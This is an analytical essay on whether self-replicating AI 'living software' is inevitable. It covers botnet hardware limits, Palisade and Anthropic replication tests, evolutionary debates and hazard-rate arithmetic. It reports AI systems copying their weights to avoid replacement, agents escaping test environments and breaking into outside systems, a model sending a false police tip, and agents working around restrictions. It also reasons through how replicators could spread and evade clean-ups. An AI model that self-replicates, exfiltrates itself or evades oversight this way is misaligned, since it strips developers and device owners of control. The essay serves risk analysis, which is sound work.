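Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. Rounding them to half a byte makes the model a quarter of the size and somewhat less accurate. The last column below shows how many of the television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, it would take to hold the rounded model.

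| Model | Weights | At 2 bytes each | At half a byte each | Television boxes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 2 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 93 |

These are minimums, because a box also needs memory for Android and for the text the model is working on. The only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's cycle would need at least 93 boxes, while a worm like Mozi fits easily on one.

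Splitting a model gets around the memory limit but doesn't add much speed. Each token has to pass through the boxes in order, so while one box is calculating, the others are mostly idle. Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up a new copy of Gemma at 0.39 tokens per second would take 71 to 150 hours, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. For the smaller Qwen model, they estimate 28 to 51 hours.

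A split model is also fragile, because it stops if any box holding a unique part drops out. Mozi's infections last 49 hours on average. If television boxes dropped out at random at the same rate, a group of 15 would lose one about every three hours, and between 20 and 50 boxes before it finished a single copy. The group could keep spares and replace lost boxes, but a program that reproduces this slowly would still need devices that are rarely cleaned. Some neglected devices do stay infected for much longer than 49 hours.

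Tom's Hardware calculates that if each device took 28 hours to set up, infecting two million, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet had, would take around 6,300 years of agents' work. But the agents would work at the same time. Two million boxes in groups of 15 make about 133,000 groups, and a population that starts with one group needs 17 doublings to reach that number. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, this takes between 50 and 106 days. That assumes no attempt fails, no owner cleans a box and there are always more boxes to take, so losses are a greater obstacle than slowness by itself.

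Such a population would have very little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes would have about as much as 40 H100s, the GPUs that many AI companies used a few years ago. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone could rent the equivalent of the population for $100 to $160 an hour. A criminal would have no reason to build one for its computing power, but it would have the attraction that nobody could switch it off in one place.

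A model that copies itself also has to get its weights onto the new machine. The Qwen3.5-122B file that Air and colleagues used was about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. The 50 kilobytes that define an OpenClaw agent would take a fiftieth of a second. An agent can avoid the upload by telling the new machine to download the weights from a public source. Some agents in the Palisade tests did this with Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, without any suggestion from the researchers. This is faster, but the site could block the requests.

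### What the critics say

An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* questioned the novelty of the Palisade result, describing it as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" and not a new form of machine life. The description is accurate, and nobody at Palisade had said the result was alive. But the lack of novelty matters less than it seems to, because a program doesn't need clever methods to start a population, and the Morris worm also used ordinary ones.

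The targets' weak security is a more serious problem. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thought the Palisade study was probably the first to show a model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server, but he compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Anthropic's test of the whole cycle used an even less secure environment. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

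Air and colleagues accept this about their own targets, but reply that the four kinds of flaw they used turn up regularly in real software, and that other researchers have already found small open-weight models matching the best ones at some hacking tasks. They say their main contribution is showing what happens after the break-in. The reply is only partly fair. A high success rate against a prepared server is weak evidence about the chance of success against a random one, but the Internet has so many machines that even a low rate might be enough if each attempt takes few resources. The objection is weaker for household devices, because Kimwolf found more than two million with hardly any protection.

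A replicator that carries its own model weights should be easy to notice because the files are so large. Tom's Hardware argues that moving models of many gigabytes, and then keeping their separated parts in contact, would produce enormous traffic. Air and colleagues answer that big transfers are routine where people work with AI, that their agents used several different methods, and that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. This answer works for a data centre but much less well for a television box, which normally receives a great deal of data and sends little.

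Internet providers are well placed to act on that difference. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports Anthropic's example from the Mirai botnet, in which quarantining infected homes cleared 92 per cent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. The quarantine rate is equivalent to removing about 16.5 per cent of the remaining infections each day. A replicator that doubles every 71 to 150 hours grows by only about 12 to 26 per cent a day, even if every attempt works. Under the same quarantine, it would shrink at the slow end of that range. At the fast end, ordinary failures and the loss of individual machines would probably cancel the small remaining growth.

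Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech computer scientist who helped to study Mirai, doubts that splitting one model across several devices counts as self-replication. He is right about the television boxes. The researchers had put a single copy of Gemma on 15 boxes, and the number of copies would have increased only if those 15 boxes had set up another complete model on other boxes. Anthropic estimated how long this would take but did not do it. If a group of boxes did manage it, spreading each copy across 15 machines would not rule out self-replication, just as having many cells does not rule it out for animals.

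Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the Anthropic research technically interesting but its presentation somewhat exaggerated. He did not consider running a model on cheap television equipment a major threat in itself. Infobae's writer observes that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open weights are presented as the danger, but adds that this doesn't make the experiment false. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the possibility of a self-replicating system is worth studying, but says nobody knows how likely it is.

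### Who would give the instruction

In all the successful copying described so far, a person had told the agent to spread. Critics regard this as a weakness, and it does limit what the results show about whether AI systems would try to escape without being told to. Premise 4 requires only that a founder appear, and someone who wanted one could write the prompt. In the Palisade chain, each copy also received the prompt, so a single instruction was enough for three generations.

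Many people could give that instruction. Every model that copied itself in the Palisade tests is free to download, as are the harnesses, and Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Companies' policies also no longer do much to delay the release of models with this ability. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't delay a release.

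It is harder to argue that a founder could arise without a human instigator. Air and colleagues collect the evidence that models sometimes try to copy themselves unprompted. In one study, more than half of the models tested tried to do so when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a replacement was planned. A third found that Claude 3 Opus tried this in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent normally. Each of these tests gave the model a particular reason to copy itself. The UK institute looked for spontaneous attempts and found none.

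Air and colleagues expect this to change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that survives longer and controls more resources is more likely to finish. The argument is plausible, but it gives an agent a reason to keep going only until the task is done. An agent that copied itself to finish a task would be adding temporary help rather than starting a wild population, unless the copies had no way to detect when the task was done.

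Some agents have already acted outside their tests. Digital Trends reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and left notes for other agents. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* adds that OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents that were "unexpected or concerning", and that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. It said that in most of its own cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

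These incidents show that agents can get past the limits their developers set, and that developers don't always notice quickly. Neither Digital Trends nor Tom's Guide describes an agent installing a copy of itself on the systems it reached, or continuing to run there after the company shut it down. The notes came closest to a lasting trace, and they would have helped only agents that the company was still running.

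In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The worm that Guan and colleagues built is the closest so far because it carries its own model, takes the computing power it needs and copies itself for several generations. It exists in a closed network at a university that restricts access to the worm's code. Other people have the same kinds of model and could write their own harness, so premise 4 now depends less on any missing ability than on whether one of them does so and finds enough vulnerable machines with GPUs.

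## Whether AI systems would evolve as wild or domesticated populations

The Mozi botnet spreads without anyone running it, but it seems to have stopped changing. AI systems keep changing as developers retrain them, users alter the models they download, and agents rewrite their own instructions, but people mostly decide which versions to copy. Under Premise 5, living software would evolve as well as survive. For an AI population to evolve in the wild, it would need both a supply of inherited changes and a way of reproducing that people don't control. In 2026, people publicly disputed whether AI is heading that way.

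### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI may soon begin to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires copying, inheritance, variation and selection. The part that varies can be a whole model or only an agent's code, its instructions or a small part of its weights.

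AI systems could evolve in two settings. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and the variants that are good at spreading become more common.

Breeding is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives examples from the PNAS paper, including Promptbreeder, which improves a model's instructions by repeated variation and selection. Another is AutoML-Zero, which started from basic arithmetic and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. Tierra is still the main example of the ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved there, though no one had intended them to.

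Müller and colleagues think some recent systems are moving towards the ecosystem end. Their most striking case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The agents get better at coding, and therefore at producing their successors. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. He is right about this system, because an agent that was very good at copying itself but couldn't fix bugs would leave few descendants in the archive.

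The PNAS paper's discussion of the supply of variation matters more for premise 5. An agent can pass on what it has learned by leaving notes for later copies, as in Anthropic's hardware tests. Developers can also train an improvement into the weights, or store it in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. They can merge two models by combining their weights.

An agent could also borrow existing code, much as bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by taking in a gene that another lineage has already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the suggestion that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. Random changes break computer worms, which is largely why worms have not evolved on their own. An agent that adds tested code, and tries it before copying itself, avoids most of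 that problem.

### Resistant pests, rabies and livestock

Resistance is the most relevant biological case. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that defeat the control. Bacteria and insect pests have repeatedly evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides in this way.

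The effect can be very fast. Suppose that a million copies of a program are running, and that one in 10,000 can evade a particular clean-up. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises each time by a factor of

0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

Evasive copies make up about 0.9 per cent of the population after one clean-up, 45 per cent after two and almost 99 per cent after three.

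But this works only if evasive variants exist. At the same odds, a population of 200 copies has only about a 2 per cent chance of containing an evasive one. The Mozi botnet had no source of new variants, and an update that shut down much of it doesn't seem to have made the rest harder to remove. Resistance is therefore a good reason to expect survival in a large, varied population, but not among the first few hundred copies.

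Müller and colleagues point out that the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. An AI system therefore wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to exploit them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger starts only with superhuman AI. The example is weaker evidence that a wild population will appear, because rabies acquired its abilities through a long history of spreading between mammals, and AI systems have no such history. They may not need one, though, since they learn how to appeal to people from human writing.

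Another of their cases is the cyanobacteria, whose oxygen made much of the Earth hostile to earlier microbes. This example shows how much harm a successful replicator can do without intending any, but it doesn't show how likely a new replicator is to succeed.

Their comparison with livestock is about control. Farmers selected for more milk or bigger fruit, which didn't help cows or apple trees escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI systems escape. Boudry answers that decades of improvement have taken chess computers far beyond every grandmaster without making them harder to control.

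A chess program can only choose moves, but the abilities that make an agent useful include writing code, managing servers and finding security flaws. It would need the same abilities to copy itself. In the Palisade Research tests, successive Claude models became much better at installing a model on machines they had broken into. So selection for usefulness can produce the ability to replicate as a side effect. Boudry's example still gives some reason to doubt that it would also produce a tendency to replicate unasked.

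### The case for domestication

Boudry had already set out most of his position in *The Selfish Machine?*, written with the philosopher Simon Friederich. The paper responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, so Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between countries to produce selfish AI.

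Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and over many generations dogs became meeker and more obedient. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so we can't use them to predict which traits will spread. Hendrycks' conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses, but his argument establishes only that there would be selection of some kind.

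They also treat "Darwinian" as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Evolution is most fully Darwinian when copying is accurate but not perfect, most changes are small, and traits pass from parents to offspring. AI development is less Darwinian because engineers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and, most importantly, intelligent people choose what survives.

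Boudry and Friederich suggest that competition between companies would not necessarily undermine that choice. They point out that aviation became much safer in a fiercely competitive market because passengers and regulators punished accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works. Still, breeders improved plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

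Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Domestication here means only that people control reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most choose their own mates.

The argument seriously weakens Hendrycks' claim that market competition is already enough to produce selfish AI. It weakens premise 5 much less, because living software need not be power-hungry and would by definition be outside human control. Boudry also grants much of what the inevitability argument needs. He finds it plausible that some AI systems are "bound" to go feral eventually, through an accident or because somebody releases them, and he expects that they would then be very hard to eliminate completely. But he denies that this is close, or that it would be the end of the world.

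### How much control has to fail

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded that July in *Reply to Boudry*. They say that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and a rare catastrophic fault may never show up in tests. They add that a system that deceives people gains influence over them, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and could use that influence to start making copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences.

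In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits. He also denies that present models really deceive anyone for their own benefit, because the success of the deception has no effect on their future copies. A moth with false eyes on its wings, by contrast, does depend on deception to survive. This distinction is useful for judging whether AI already has evolved interests. But a copy that misled its owner about what it was doing would stay on the machine longer, whatever the origin of the behaviour. If it reproduced in the meantime, the feedback that Boudry finds missing would begin.

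Müller and colleagues cite the Palisade tests and an earlier study of self-copying models as evidence that the danger is near. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. The Palisade agents were also following a person's instruction, so those tests don't show that control is failing. The two sides also disagree about the precautionary principle, which Boudry thinks has led to deaths in other fields, but they agree on banning the release of self-replicating agents.

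Müller and colleagues and Boudry disagree mainly about how complete a failure of control would have to be. Müller and colleagues want control of reproduction to be absolute, since any gap can be exploited. Boudry thinks that selfish drives would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. For living software, the first question is whether an escaped copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it, so neither standard is quite right.

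Suppose that ten agents escape each month and that each copy makes 0.8 further copies on average. A line then dies out after about five copies, counting the first, because

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The ten escapes produce about 40 new copies in all before every line dies out. If the average is 1.2 instead, each line still has roughly a 69 per cent chance of dying out early through bad luck, assuming that the number of copies each one makes varies at random around the average. But the chance that at least one of the ten lines lasts is about 98 per cent. A small improvement in the program or a small lapse by defenders could raise the average by that much.

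This gives some support to the stricter view. Suppose each copy makes 0.8 others on average, and one new copy in a thousand inherits a change that raises its average above one. Forty new copies a month would give about a 4 per cent monthly chance of producing such a copy, and about a 91 per cent chance over five years. These rates are invented, and an improved copy could still die out by chance, but the example shows how repeated failed escapes could eventually lead to a successful one. This would be much less likely if each copy made only 0.2 others, because ten escapes would then produce only two or three new copies, and an improvement would have to be much larger to raise the average above one.

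An intelligent population might not evolve blindly, even after it escaped. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems would plan their own improvements, so natural selection would have little effect. Planning would change where new variants come from. But no single agent in a population scattered over many people's computers could decide which copies survived, because that would depend partly on owners and security companies. Agents whose plans worked would leave more copies than those whose plans failed. Whether the changes were accidental or deliberate matters little for premise 5, as long as later copies inherited them.

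### Are feral animals a fair comparison?

Feral pigs and pigeons descend from wild animals that found their own food and mates, and domestication left most of that ability in place. AI systems have no wild ancestors. A commenter on Boudry's essay made this point and found it reassuring, because feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. On this view, an escaped AI would keep much of the docility people had selected for.

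The lack of wild ancestors does make escape harder. An AI system would have no inherited ability to survive on its own, so it might be more like maize, which depends on people to sow its seeds. Boudry uses a similar argument against Müller and colleagues' warning in PNAS of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. The virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that natural selection had been shaping for transmission long before it infected people, whereas people have always selected AI systems. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison, and that they meant only that people knew the routes to such a pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them. Their reply doesn't address his point about evolution.

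A better answer is that a replicator doesn't have to evolve the ability to spread. Robert Morris wrote it into his worm, and the team behind the 2026 AI worm supplied it in the harness. Docility is also less reassuring in software than in dogs, because a person who has a model's weights can quickly train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and every copy of the retrained model will inherit the change.

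### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the best existing test of this question, because no company controls their copying. For example, one user might retrain such a model to write better Japanese, another might retrain it to refuse less, and a third might merge the results and publish a model that thousands of people download. Models copied and modified this way form a population with variation, inheritance and selection.

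Müller and colleagues say that the evolution of AI systems looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, website operators may select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers produced local varieties of crops without a central plan, and different owners bred dogs for different traits. He argues that such varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

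Boudry describes what happens now more accurately. Somebody chooses to make each download in the example, and if people lost interest, the files would sit unused on their disks. His argument about variety is less convincing, because premise 5 requires only one lineage that can keep itself going, not that AI systems converge, and breeding in many directions gives more chances of producing one.

Control could also weaken gradually without any escape. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. Something similar could happen if people still owned the computers but agents chose most of the models installed on them. In the Palisade tests, some agents decided on their own to download weights from Hugging Face. If a model tended to pick models from its own family when setting up other agents, that tendency would spread even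 though no person had wanted it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, offer a way to tell how far this has gone. They would check an AI system for five properties:

- it can start new copies of itself;
- its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist in later versions;
- it has some means of varying, such as retraining or rewriting itself;
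- something selects among the variants, whether a test, a market or the need to avoid removal;
- it can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

A file of weights on a disk can't start copies or act, but the same weights could have all five properties in a harness with a command line, a lasting memory and a cloud account. So whether a model is domesticated depends on how somebody has set it up. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to stop agents from acquiring cloud servers on their own. Companies could do this for the agents they host, but it would be hard to make everyone who has downloaded a model comply.

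| Population | What decides which members are copied | Source of new variation | If people lost interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Breeders | Mutation and crossing | Some dogs would live and breed on their own |
| Downloadable models | Developers and users, and sometimes agents | People retrain and merge models | Copying would largely stop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program that applies tests people chose | A language model rewrites the agents | The run would end |
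| Spore.fun agents | A rule about token prices that developers set | Random changes to settings | Their income would stop |
| Mozi | Nobody | None known | It would keep spreading |

The AI populations in the table all have a supply of variation but depend on continued human interest. Mozi does not depend on that interest, but it has no supply of variation. A single program could in principle have both variation and independence from human interest. The 2026 AI worm comes fairly close, but the week-long experiments with it were too short to show whether useful changes would build up.

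### Partners, tumours and small competitors

People and AI could also evolve together as a single unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that parents could pass the algorithms on their AI devices to devices assigned to their children. If the combination of person and device affected how well families did, selection would begin to act on the combination. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence between people and AI could eventually join them into such a unit. The complex cell began with a similar merger, when one microbe came to live inside another.

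AI in such a partnership might persist without anyone choosing it, much as nobody chooses to keep the descendants of those microbes in their own cells. But it wouldn't live wild on the Internet, because it would reproduce only when people did. Today's large language models are further from wild evolution than even a herd of cattle. Rainey doubts that present AI systems are populations in the relevant sense, and he observes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that large language models are updated repeatedly and accumulate improvements but do not reproduce independently.

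The same paper describes transmissible cancers, which may be a better comparison than feral dogs. A few cancers have escaped the body's control and now pass from animal to animal as independent, evolving lineages. They are known in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. Like an AI agent, the original cell was part of a larger system that supported it and limited its reproduction. These cancers show that such a part can found a lasting wild lineage, but this seldom happens, since almost every tumour dies with the animal it grew in. An agent that copied itself to finish a task would usually be like an ordinary tumour, because its copies would stop running when the account closed or the company shut them down.

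Alex Washburne, a mathematical biologist who wrote about Anthropic's self-replication tests in October 2026, thinks AI has widened the range of things a replicating program can do, such as writing a convincing message to each victim. He doubts that copying is what makes AI new, because tools have always multiplied through people who found them useful, and computer viruses have copied themselves for decades.

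Washburne expects competition to favour small, specialised models. He bases this on the ecologist David Tilman's R* rule. If several species depend on the same scarce resource, the winner is the one that can keep reproducing when the least of it is left, because it uses the resource down to a level at which the others die out.

The rule fits the simple model of worms used for Mozi, where the scarce resource is uninfected machines. With *b* and *d* again standing for the daily rates of spread and removal, a worm holds its numbers steady when the share of uninfected machines is *d*/*b*. Take an AI worm that carries a large model, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4. It needs at least 80 per cent of machines to be free. Now suppose that a stripped-down variant copies itself twice as fast, so that *b* = 1. It spreads until only 40 per cent are free. At that point each copy of the large worm makes 0.5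 × 0.4 = 0.2 new copies a day while 0.4 are lost, so the large worm dies out. (This assumes that a machine can hold only one of them.)

Evolution might therefore make AI replicators simpler, as it did with Tierra's programs, although Müller and colleagues worry about AI that keeps increasing its own complexity. In the wild, a large model would have to make up for its size by finding new ways into machines or avoiding removal. If it did so only occasionally, smaller variants could replace it in between. A mixed population might last longer, with a few large models finding new methods and many small programs using them, provided that the small programs didn't displace the large models.

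A population could also remain partly dependent on people for a long time, as digital proto-life. Müller and colleagues say that self-maintenance, which people still provide, is one of the thresholds AI has not crossed. Ulrich's scenarios, in which software gains money and influence without general intelligence, would fit this intermediate state. Programs could copy themselves, vary and compete while thousands of customers and companies paid for the computers, each of which could stop paying but could not make the others stop. Such a population would count as living software only if it could survive after the people who benefited from it lost interest. The nearest real example is Spore.fun, where all the agents bred were dead within five months.

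## What "inevitable" would have to mean

If all five premises are true, somebody will release a founder, its descendants will survive and evolve, and living software will exist. But an event that will happen can still be preventable. For example, a council that has set a date for demolishing a building could still cancel the demolition. Living software is inevitable only if the premises would hold whatever people did, and premises 4 and 5 are largely about what people do.

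### Four predictions

Writers have used "inevitable" and similar words for predictions of very different strength:

1. A program that can sustain itself gets loose at least once.
2. Its descendants persist.
3. They evolve without anyone's help.
4. They fill every niche on the Internet.

Living software needs the first three. Mozi has arguably met the first two, since it still spreads with nobody running it, but nobody has found a program on the open Internet that meets the third. The fourth is far more demanding. Wild programs would have to keep their hold on machines that owners patch and monitor, and win customers from companies' own agents, which can charge less. Dibbell's remark about "a niche that will be filled" requires only one niche, while Hanson expects artificial life to occupy far more niches than biology has.

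Evidence that a program will escape is only limited evidence that its descendants will persist, evolve unaided or fill every niche. As an invented example, suppose that a self-sustaining program has a 95 per cent chance of getting loose within fifty years. Suppose also that its descendants persist in 60 per cent of those cases, evolve unaided in half of the cases where they persist, and fill every niche in a tenth of the cases where they evolve. The chances of the four predictions are then 95, 57, 28.5 and just under 3 per cent. A second founder could succeed where the first had failed, but someone could still be nearly sure of an escape and think living software less likely than not.

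### Whatever anyone does, or unless people act

"Inevitable" can mean that something will happen whatever anyone does, as an eclipse will, or that it will happen unless somebody prevents it. An engineer who calls the failure of a neglected dam inevitable usually means the second, and hopes somebody will repair the dam. Most warnings about self-copying AI, including McCulloch's, are meant the same way.

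Farmer and Belin's argument from economic incentives falls between the two. People could decline to build artificial life, but many would gain by building it, so it is unlikely that everyone would decline. If "inevitable" means this, the evidence has to come from how well people coordinate. The spread of life across the Earth has little bearing on that, because the seeds that reached Surtsey did not have to overcome an agreement among people to keep them out.

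### Enough attempts

Anyone defending the stronger meaning can appeal to numbers. If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

as with species arriving in a new country. With *p* at one in a thousand, this is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. It approaches certainty for any fixed *p* above zero, so an advocate doesn't need to know what *p* is, only that it isn't zero and that people will keep trying.

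The attempts have to be independent, though, and similar programs may all fail for the same reason. If there is an even chance that some common defence stops every program of a certain kind, no number of attempts with that kind can raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. Each failure is also evidence that such a defence exists. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the defence stops every attempt or that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, then after 5,000 failures they should think the first about 150 times more likely than the second.

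The malware record gives some idea of how small *p* has been. Attackers made more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. If each program had a one-in-100,000 chance of founding an evolving population, the chance that all of them would fail would be less than one in a thousand. But none of those programs contained an AI model that could write code, and many weren't built to spread, so they are a poor guide to *p* today.

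Nor does *p* have to stay fixed. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves after every hundred attempts, the chances of all the attempts, however many there are, add up to no more than

100 × (0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + …) = 0.2,

and the chance that any of them ever succeeds is about 18 per cent. Endless attempts make success certain only if their individual chances add up to an unlimited total.

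### A risk that changes over time

It is often easier to work with time than with attempts. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here the event is the founding of a lasting population, and the rate depends both on how many attempts people make and on how likely each one is to work. If *H* is the hazard rate summed over time, the chance that the event has not happened by time *T* is

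exp(−*H*).

At a steady 5 per cent a year, *H* is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 after fifty years. The chance of no event is exp(−2.5), or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 92 per cent.

If the rate starts at 5 per cent a year and declines continuously at 10 per cent a year because defences keep improving, its sum over all future time is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. The chance that the event never happens is then exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, so the chance that it ever happens is about 39 per cent.

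| Yearly hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 5% and rises at 10% a year | 58% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Steady 5% | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| Starts at 5% and falls at 10% a year, but never below 0.5% | 27% | 44% | 100% |
| Starts at 5% and falls at 10% a year without limit | 27% | 39% | 39% |

Living software is therefore certain only if defences never reduce the yearly risk fast enough to keep the sum finite. An advocate can reasonably say that they never will, since there will always be some neglected devices and somebody reckless. The third row of the table shows this case, with a risk that never falls below 0.5 per cent a year. Even then, it would take more than five centuries to reach a 95 per cent chance, and the Internet would have to last that long in a recognisable form. Few people who call living software inevitable have such a timescale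 in mind.

The rate is probably rising now, because models are getting better at copying themselves and more people can run them. The falling curves show what could happen later if defences improve faster than attacks.

### The forecasts of 2026

Several people put dates on parts of this in 2026.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Freeman | Small models able to complete a simplified replication test | End of 2026 | Small models' past rate of improvement |
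| Dario Amodei | A swarm of agents possibly able to take over the Internet with a lasting botnet | March to September 2027 | AI is speeding up its own development, and agents have already attacked outside systems |
| Chris Canal | Self-replicating models becoming a real worry | Summer 2027 | AI companies use their own tools for research |
| Michael Bailey | Self-replicating models in some form | No date | AI could take over the work of adapting malware to new devices |

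On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman predicted that models of up to 30 billion weights would match the much larger GLM-5.2 in ability by the end of the year, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. They were forecasting what models will be able to do, not whether anyone will release one. The researchers had also left the devices in that test open, so a small model could pass the test when predicted and still fail against most real devices.

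Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further a month earlier. He was concerned partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm more capable than those agents but equally misaligned could take over the whole Internet within six to twelve months. Such a botnet would be far larger than living software needs to be, but it might not qualify as living, since agents pursuing a task need not evolve or continue after the task is done. Amodei does not regard the danger as unavoidable, and argues that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

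Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models. He told Engadget that Anthropic's date was a little earlier than his own, but that its staff might know about research he couldn't see. Bailey, the Georgia Tech computer scientist, thinks self-replicating models will come, but considers their form and consequences a completely open question.

Freeman came closest to claiming the eclipse kind of inevitability. In a post on X quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), he wrote, "Regardless, whatever we do, they're coming!" The paper is more qualified. It expects "a future awash with agents", some outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, but Anthropic describes this expectation as going beyond its experiments. The researchers advised making it hard for replicators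 to spread and also preparing for a world where they are "here to stay", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The two parts of this advice are consistent if Freeman meant that some replicators will appear whatever people do, but that people can still affect how many.

Security specialists were mostly unpersuaded by Amodei's version. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, on the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs either a company's model, which the company can cut off, or an open-weight model and hardware to run it on. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint is weaker than that suggests, because the AI worm tested in 2026 ran its model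 on captured machines, which cost nothing. But it needed machines with GPUs, which are much scarcer than television boxes.

Dated forecasts are more useful than a claim that something will happen eventually, because they can fail. If the claim gives no date or rate, no finite wait could refute it. If the true hazard rate were 50 per cent a year, the probability of ten years without living software would be less than 1 per cent, so such a decade would nearly rule that rate out. At 5 per cent a year, the probability would be 61 per cent, so the same decade would hardly count against the forecast.

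### A point of no return

In the formulas above, a single success is final. In practice, that would depend on whether people could remove an established population.

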